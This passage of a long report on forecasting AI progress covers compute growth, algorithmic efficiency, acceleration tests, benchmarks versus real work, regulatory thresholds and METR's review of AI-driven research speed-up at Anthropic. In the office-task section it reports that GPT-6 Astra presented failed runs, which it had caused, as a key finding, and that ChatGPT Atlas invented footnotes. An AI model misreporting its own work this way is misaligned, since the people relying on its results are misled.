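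Individual sites are further behind. The largest data centre's computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. Running for 216 days on 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, it could do about 5.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That would exceed the 5× projection for 2028, but reaching 2 × 10²⁹ would take a site nearly four times as large or several sites working together.

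Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI suggests that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop lengthening. Without that third, growth of 5 times a year would fall to 5^(2/3), or about 2.9 times a year. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but that would cost more money.

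Money may be the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. AI developers also can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10–15% at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute grows 4 times a year and the world's grows 2.5 times, OpenAI's share would reach half in about three years.

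Forecasters disagree about whether growth will slow before 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that exponential growth will probably last until then, and lists investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and automated research as the most likely reasons the pace would change. *Slowdown After 2028* expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and natural text to run out at about the same time. If the slowdown is measured on a logarithmic scale, growth would fall from 5 times a year to between 1.5 and 1.7 times. Neither forecast can be checked yet, because both allow rapid growth until at least 2027.

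### How many models will pass a threshold

A fixed legal threshold for training compute covers more models every year. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, it increases tenfold relative to the threshold every 18 months.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It first projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumes that other models' compute, as a fraction of the largest run, will be distributed roughly as it has been in the past, adjusted for how many developers stay near the frontier. Finally, it draws a random sample of models for each year and counts those above the threshold.

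| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The count includes only separate training runs. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, so the two count as one model. A regulator that counted every released version would get a higher number.

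The 2027 projection is due for checking in a few weeks, but too many notable models have no compute figure for a proper check.

### Estimating algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the other main input to a capability forecast. Researchers usually measure it as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Better training data counts too, so "software progress" might be a more accurate name.

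One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute each year, and fit a line. Another is to fit a statistical model to performance, compute and date together. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* took the second approach in 2024, using models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The conference version gives the same central estimate but a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to an improvement of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

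Compute and methods improved together over those years, so the data can't easily show which one caused the gains. Ho and colleagues tried to separate them with the capability scale behind the ECI:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Models in one family, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, share a training recipe, so differences between them show the effect of compute alone. The average k across three Llama families was 0.168. With k fixed at this value, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

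The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives a factor of 20. A low k means that extra compute improves capabilities only a little, so more of the progress must come from better methods. The factors ranged from 1 to 50. On the central estimate, better methods alone would raise the ECI by about 7 points a year, roughly half of the frontier's total gain in that data.

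Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score with open models. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it found that the efficiency of running models, rather than training them, tripled each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier capability falls, and got 16-fold or 60-fold a year depending on how it averaged the results. Models that catch up can learn from the outputs of stronger ones, which saves compute but doesn't help a developer at the frontier.

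In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses a rate of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. His guess includes post-training, which the published estimates mostly leave out for lack of data.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by a fixed factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains from these improvements and from the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but using all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

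The Transformer's advantage also grew with compute. It needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 2023 compute levels and accounted for a total 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since the LSTM. The switch to Transformers contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale (ln(352 × 3.7) / ln 3,360).

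One invention can therefore look like years of steady progress. Suppose a new design's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and developers use four times as much compute each year. Its measured advantage then grows by a factor of 2^(log₁₀ 4), or about 1.5, each year, even if nobody invents anything else. If compute stopped growing, the advantage would too, so a forecast that combines slower compute growth with an unchanged rate of algorithmic progress could be too optimistic.

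The conclusions extrapolate from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs about a million times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation, that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they might look for other kinds of improvement. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach later estimated progress at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. That estimate excludes gains from data, which Ho thinks may be the largest source.

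### Testing for a change of pace

The simplest test for acceleration fits a line that can bend once:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Here y is measured capability, t is time, and t₀ is the date of the bend. The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it. A computer tries many dates for the bend and keeps the one that fits best.

A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the curve's prediction errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall on the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index.

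Epoch AI has since updated the ECI result with data up to September 2026. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Roughly 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so these rates imply a doubling every 4.3 months for reasoning models and every 10 months for non-reasoning models.

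On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other is at 132.6. This gap is a one-off gain worth about nine months of progress at the old rate.

That jump may explain why the acceleration seems to start before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had used a line that could bend but not jump, and put a 90% acceleration in April 2024, five months before those models. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem with METR's data, where the faster trend seems to start in February or March 2024. But the two ECI lines, if extended, cross in early February 2024, so a line that can't jump has to bend near then, even if nothing changed until September. The essay also points out that several models without built-in reasoning lie on METR's faster trend, which the jump doesn't explain.

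### How soon could anyone tell?

Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores in which the pace of progress suddenly doubles. When noise was moderate and the acceleration affected every model, their method detected the change within two or three months. It also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions.

Suppose the method always detects a doubling in the pace of progress, but gives a false alarm 38% of the time when there is none. If the chance of a doubling is 10%, the probability that an alarm is correct is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38), or 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

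Acceleration may take longer to detect in real data. If growth in the ECI frontier sped up from 14 to 28 points a year, the frontier would be only 3.5 points above the old trend line after three months. In June 2026, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record model extended about 5 points above the line, so the faster trend would take more than four months to rise above that interval.

### When measures agree for the same reason

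The ECI and the time horizon use different methods and mostly different tasks, so a single mistake is unlikely to explain the acceleration in both. The mathematics index adds less independent evidence because it shares several tests with the ECI.

Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's study rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which are easy to grade and so easy to train on. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But the study had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

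The acceleration on checkable tasks is well supported, but the agreement between these measures is weak evidence of acceleration on other work. If developers directed more training at mathematics and programming, both main measures would speed up even if progress in other areas didn't.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Epoch AI fitted its ECI trend line to record-setting models up to June 2026, so later models are a fair test of it. At the end of August, the best model was still Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, about 2.5 points below the line, and anyone checking then might have reported a slowdown. In mid-September, the line was at about 166, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, near the top of the interval for that month, but that score comes from the Bayesian version of the index that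 Epoch AI introduced the same month, so the comparison is rough.

An earlier test went worse. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted to the data available at the start of September 2024 would have underestimated progress over the following year, because reasoning models arrived that month.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast illustrates how the choice of window affects a projection. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She set her prediction slightly above the long-run trend to allow for a possible acceleration. The table takes a later estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon, 320 minutes, and projects it to the end of 2026 at three doubling times that METR has published.

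| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 7 months | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 125 hours |

By March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the January forecast "much too conservative" and guessed over 100 hours. The working-week horizon reported in November, taken as 40 hours, is already at the 80th percentile of the January forecast, although it comes from METR's newer task suite. The January median was too low. The March guess is harder to judge, because a 40-hour horizon in September would reach only about 80 hours by the end of December if it doubled every 3.6 months.

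### Exponential or faster?

If AI systems eventually manage any task that people can do, however long, their time horizon becomes infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so one of the time horizon's developers at METR thinks there is a good argument that growth will at some point become faster than exponential. It is hard to know when this will happen and how much faster growth will be. In one well-known forecasting model, changing a parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" can move the predicted arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

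Suppose, as a simplification, that the horizon is 5 hours at the end of 2025, the next doubling takes six months, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. Reaching 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work, requires 12 doublings, which take 6 × (1 − r¹²) / (1 − r) months, or 72 months if r = 1.

| r | Kind of growth | Horizon reaches 20,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
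| 0.8 | Much faster than exponential | 2028 |
| 0.9 | Faster than exponential | 2029 |
| 1.0 | Exponential | end of 2031 |
| 1.1 | Slower than exponential | 2036 |
| 1.2 | Much slower than exponential | 2045 |

With r = 0.9, the doubling times shrink fast enough that the formula gives an infinite horizon after 60 months, at the end of 2030. No real quantity can keep growing that way, so the formula must fail before then.

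These cases are hard to tell apart using past data. Epoch AI found that several faster-than-linear curves predicted its capability measures about equally well, and the Bayesian reanalysis that disputed METR's 80% horizons also concluded that the data aren't enough to distinguish between growth paths. In the example, the first two doublings take 10.8 months if r is 0.8 and 13.2 months if it is 1.2. A twofold error in a single measured horizon shifts the curve by about six months, which is more than the 2.4-month difference between the two cases.

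## Testing whether scores carry over to real work

The evidence for the recent acceleration is strong only for tasks that a program can grade, which excludes most of what people do at work. To find out whether higher scores mean better work, researchers have asked experts to grade models' output, timed people using AI, set tasks that call for judgement, and studied how AI companies use their own agents.

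### Office tasks marked by the people who do them

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to get AI agents to do three parts of his job, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). Claude Code built a working copy of the website for a complex economic model, but many of the copy's predictions were badly off. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied another article into the newsletter's publishing software but made up the footnotes.

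Epoch AI has since expanded this into a larger study. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported how six models did on 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research project planning. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got about as much context as a new hire, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

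Epoch AI marked the models' output against the criteria it would use for an employee's work. A model's score is the share of those criteria it met, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on 17 November that none of a newer group of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for employees.

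A score of 65% can make a model look closer to doing the job than it is, because the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, so trusting the result would have been worse than not running the experiment.

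This kind of study can reveal failures that nobody would have thought to test for. But 11 tasks from one office are a small sample, and the markers judge by that office's own preferences. Allowing only one attempt, with no feedback, is also harsher than what a new hire faces.

Epoch AI also drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Keeping the chart as a twelfth task with full marks would have raised an average of 65% to about 68%. Average scores could therefore stay flat over several rounds while models took over more of the work.

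### Passing the tests and finishing the job

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional produced for the same project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The Center for AI Safety has since found that newer models automate substantially more.

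All-or-nothing marking of this kind lowers scores sharply, as with the ten-step task in the section on benchmark design. A model with an independent 65% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. To meet all 20 in half its attempts, it would need a 96.6% chance on each. Real errors tend to cluster, so scores fall less than this, but the drop can still be severe. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test of office work on which the leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the tasks.

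The same article reports that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. They meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a person would catch only by combining several sources. Expert marking therefore gets slower and more expensive as models improve, and a hurried marker will give too much credit.

Success also falls when people judge a whole piece of code instead of relying on automatic tests. METR has found that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests are not good enough to be merged into the project's main code. The tests check what the program does, but maintainers also want readable code that follows the project's conventions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists this work among its efforts to learn how benchmark success translates into real-world impact.

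OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found the opposite problem, tests that reject correct solutions. Both faults can occur in the same benchmark, so a score can understate how often models fix the bug while overstating how often anyone would use the fix.

Even a test with expert marking can leave out much of a job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to track real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do the whole job. On one of the three, OpenAI's GDPval, GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts by the time of Ho's experiment. Ho noted that the economic effects of AI were still muted, but this is weak evidence against the benchmark because companies take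 time to adopt even a tool that works.

### Trials with developers

Scoring a model's output doesn't show whether it saves anyone time, since somebody still has to write the instructions and fix the mistakes. A randomised trial can measure this directly. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers in 2025, randomly choosing which tasks they could use AI on. The developers were 19% slower with AI, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, although they believed it had made them faster.

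That result applies to the models of early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported new data suggesting that more recent models do speed developers up substantially. It also concluded that the study's design had become unreliable, because some developers refused to take part or held back certain tasks when they expected AI to help a lot.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. With AI, the ten tasks take eight hours, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps two of those four out of the trial, the remaining eight tasks take seven hours with AI, and the measured saving falls to 12.5%. If the developer keeps out all four, the measured saving is zero. The more useful AI becomes, the more reason developers have to avoid working without it, so the error grows as the models improve.

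Many developers now also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. If a developer runs three one-hour tasks side by side and each takes 90 minutes, each task appears 50% slower, but the developer finishes all three in 90 minutes instead of three hours.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids most of these problems. All participants used AI to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster, and they were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The researchers counted eight hours of active human work, excluding time spent waiting for an agent. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

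This is direct evidence that a better model helps people get more done. But it comes from a single task whose result can be measured by time. It also compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

### Tasks that call for judgement

When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to use and which information to prioritise.

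The November update by Kinniment and colleagues therefore included judgement tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true only if the bar is lower than being useful to METR. In that case, the models have improved a good deal but haven't yet produced a design the staff find useful.

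In the other task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already tested Opus 5.5 in September on a broadly similar dataset, a collection of rated conceptual arguments called LMCA.

If human ratings are the answer key, a program can grade a model's judgement automatically. But people disagree about philosophy, so a fair comparison needs to measure how closely one person's ratings match everyone else's. A model with better judgement than the raters would also lose points for disagreeing with them. Having experts score new designs avoids that problem, but takes hours of their time and gives only a few data points. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the METR update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

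### OpenAI's records of its own agents

AI companies can also study the tasks their staff hand to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
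| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's success curve gives a rough way to compare these figures with time horizons. If the two groups are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints), the curve reaches 50% success at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This time horizon doubles every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's latest measurements. The October horizon is about an eighteenth of the 40 hours reported for recent models on METR's tasks.

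These horizons are rough because each rests on two points and lies close to or below the shortest tasks in the data. Some of the eighteenfold gap, though probably not most of it, may also come from how the two organisations count hours, since METR's testers are new to each task and OpenAI's employees know their own systems.

Success also varied widely between kinds of work. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. The overall rate therefore depends on what researchers delegate. If agents did only these two kinds of work and the share of monitoring rose from 30% to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

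The choice of tasks could also bias the trend downwards. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report, from September, found that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If they hand over harder tasks as soon as agents can do the easier ones, the success rate understates the improvement.

Records of this kind cover far more real work than any trial, but outsiders can't check them, and both the success rates and the human times are estimates. They also don't show whether the work was worth the money. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. OpenAI cautioned in September that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its figures for agent use, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

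### Inflated scores or missing parts?

Benchmarks may overstate what models can do, because developers train heavily on gradable tasks and some test items leak into training data. Or the scores may be accurate for what they cover, but real work also involves tasks that no test includes, such as noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. Changing one feature of a benchmark at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

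| Change to the benchmark | What a fall in success would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| New, unpublished tasks of the same kind and difficulty, graded the same way | Leaks or narrow training inflated the scores |
| The same output, marked by experts | The automatic tests leave out part of the job |
| The same task, but the model has to find the background information itself | The benchmark supplied context that real work doesn't |
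| The same task, with a hidden flaw in the setup | The benchmark didn't test whether models notice problems |

METR's work on SWE-bench is an example of the second row, and it suggests that the benchmark leaves out part of the real work. Epoch AI's office tasks differ from benchmarks in all these ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference matters. Still, the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worst on those that needed broader judgement. If their benchmark scores were mostly inflated, they should have struggled with unfamiliar coding work too.

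Open-weight models did struggle with it. Epoch AI already suspected their developers of tuning them more aggressively to benchmarks, so inflated scores are a more likely explanation in their case, but 11 tasks are too few to be sure.

The 25% success rate of OpenAI's agents on serving code fits this pattern less well, because developers can train on code more easily than on other work. The task may be hard because the code has to fit into a large system that only the company uses, which would be another missing part. Testing the same agents on equally hard serving code in a small, self-contained project would show whether that is the reason.

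The best evidence that benchmark gains carry over is that models have also improved at real work. OpenAI's estimate of their success on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, and newer models do substantially better on the Remote Labor Index. If scores were rising only because of leaks and narrow training, success on real work would have stayed flat. For the leading closed models, the gap between benchmark scores and real work is therefore probably due more to parts of the work that benchmarks leave out than to inflated scores. Epoch AI could test this better by giving every new model the same set of office tasks, including the ones models have already mastered, and having people mark the results without knowing which model produced them.

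## Using the measurements to judge frontier models

Lawmakers and AI companies use these measurements to decide which models need extra precautions. Laws mostly base their thresholds on training compute, while companies' safety policies mostly base theirs on what a model can do.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. California and New York use a threshold ten times higher, which comes from a US executive order of October 2023 that President Trump later revoked.

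| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue over $500 million also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
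| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

A model above the EU threshold is only presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

Lawmakers chose compute partly because developers have to plan it in advance, so they know before training a model whether the law will apply. A compute threshold also exempts almost everyone who couldn't afford to train a frontier model. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million.

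Legal definitions of training compute include more than most outside estimates do. California's includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the Commission's guidelines also include compute used to generate synthetic data. A model pre-trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU threshold, but a reinforcement learning run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, like the one in the earlier example, would put it above. The compute a finished model uses to answer questions doesn't count, although reasoning for longer can make the same model more capable.

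A fixed compute threshold becomes an even less reliable guide to capability as training methods improve. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, so a developer could have matched GPT-4 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP about five months after its release. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, outperformed it using 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The remark by Anthropic's chief science officer suggests that leading models may already fall below the 10²⁶ threshold, including most of the Claude models released in 2026. If the remark included post-training, those models don't count as frontier models in California, however well they do on tests. Anthropic would still have duties there if it had trained even one model above the threshold.

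A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, so Epoch AI expects that regulators will have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold. A threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover fewer. In Epoch AI's median projection, only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, compared with 235 above 10²⁶ FLOP. But a relative threshold rises as the largest training run grows, so a model that is dangerous in 2027 could fall below it by 2030 and still be dangerous.

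### Capability thresholds in company policies

A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A company that sets a threshold promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. A list that METR published in February 2025 includes such policies from eight companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

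To show that a model is below a threshold, a company tests it on tasks that are easier than the dangerous activity but necessary for it. If the model fails them even with good tools and a generous token budget, it probably can't manage the whole activity. A model that fails all of 20 independent tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence, but if it fails all of 60, that limit falls to 5%.

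A saturated test can't show whether a model that passes it is above or below the threshold. Suppose the dangerous capability starts at 180 on a scale like the ECI, and a company has a 50-item test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 170 should score 95% and a model at 180 should score 98%, and this 3-point gap is smaller than its standard error. With a difficulty of 180 instead, the same two models should score 27% and 50%, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors.

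Once a company's tests saturate, it has to rely on softer evidence, such as asking its staff how much the model helps them. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the risk from models automating research was low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in the survey. METR's 2025 trial had already shown that developers' impressions of how much AI helps them can be unreliable.

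A company can also set a threshold for the pace of progress. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for meeting it. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

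OpenAI's policy of April 2025 put its most severe threshold for AI self-improvement at five times the pace of 2024, sustained for several months.

### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic tracks its own pace of progress with an internal version of the ECI, called the AECI, which it described in documents published with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic applies Epoch AI's method to its own collection of benchmark scores, which can include models it hasn't released. Analysts then fit one line to the index before a chosen date and another after it, and calculate acceleration by dividing the second slope by the first.

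Suppose the index rose by 15 points a year in the earlier period and by 28 points in the latest year. The ratio is 28 / 15, or 1.9. If the newest model's score is off by 4 points in either direction, the ratio could be as low as 1.6 or as high as 2.1. An error in the earlier rate would also change the ratio, which would be 2.2 if that rate were 13 points a year.

Including unreleased models can change the result. In Mowshowitz's (2026) *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. That argument is hard to defend because the internal models continue the steeper trend.

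A ratio of 2 means twice as many index points a year, which would roughly halve the doubling time of the time horizon.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

On 5 November, METR published the first detailed outside check of that pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had restricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

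| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean part of the acceleration isn't real. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

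Public data fit the lower figure better. In METR's latest estimate, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, only 1.2 times as fast as the 4.3 months implied by the ECI trend for reasoning models. But the conversion from ECI points to time horizons is rough, and the public data exclude the internal models that make Anthropic's trend line steeper.

The result is more impressive because the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes the arrival of reasoning models, when progress was already much faster than in 2023. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower, because the scores cover well-specified tasks and METR is unsure how closely they track broader ability.

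METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

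### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Let c be the share of normal capability growth that comes from larger training runs. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, improvements in methods have to come

(2 − c) / (1 − c)

times as fast to double the total. That is 2.5 times if c is a third and 3 times if it is a half.

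Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that experiments and labour matter equally, so the pace of new methods rises with the square root of labour. Finding new methods three times as fast then takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that about 10 times as much labour is needed. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

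The agreement between the two numbers is weak evidence. If the pace of new methods rose with labour to the power of two-thirds instead of one-half, a threefold speed-up would take only 5.2 times the labour. Staff estimates of their own speed-up also share the earlier survey's weakness. The calculation is more useful for showing that a modest-looking acceleration in scores can accompany a large change in how a company works.

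### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not report what that evidence showed. Cotra adds that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration. Readers can therefore partly check the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR's explanation of its cause.

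Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Has Anthropic met its threshold?

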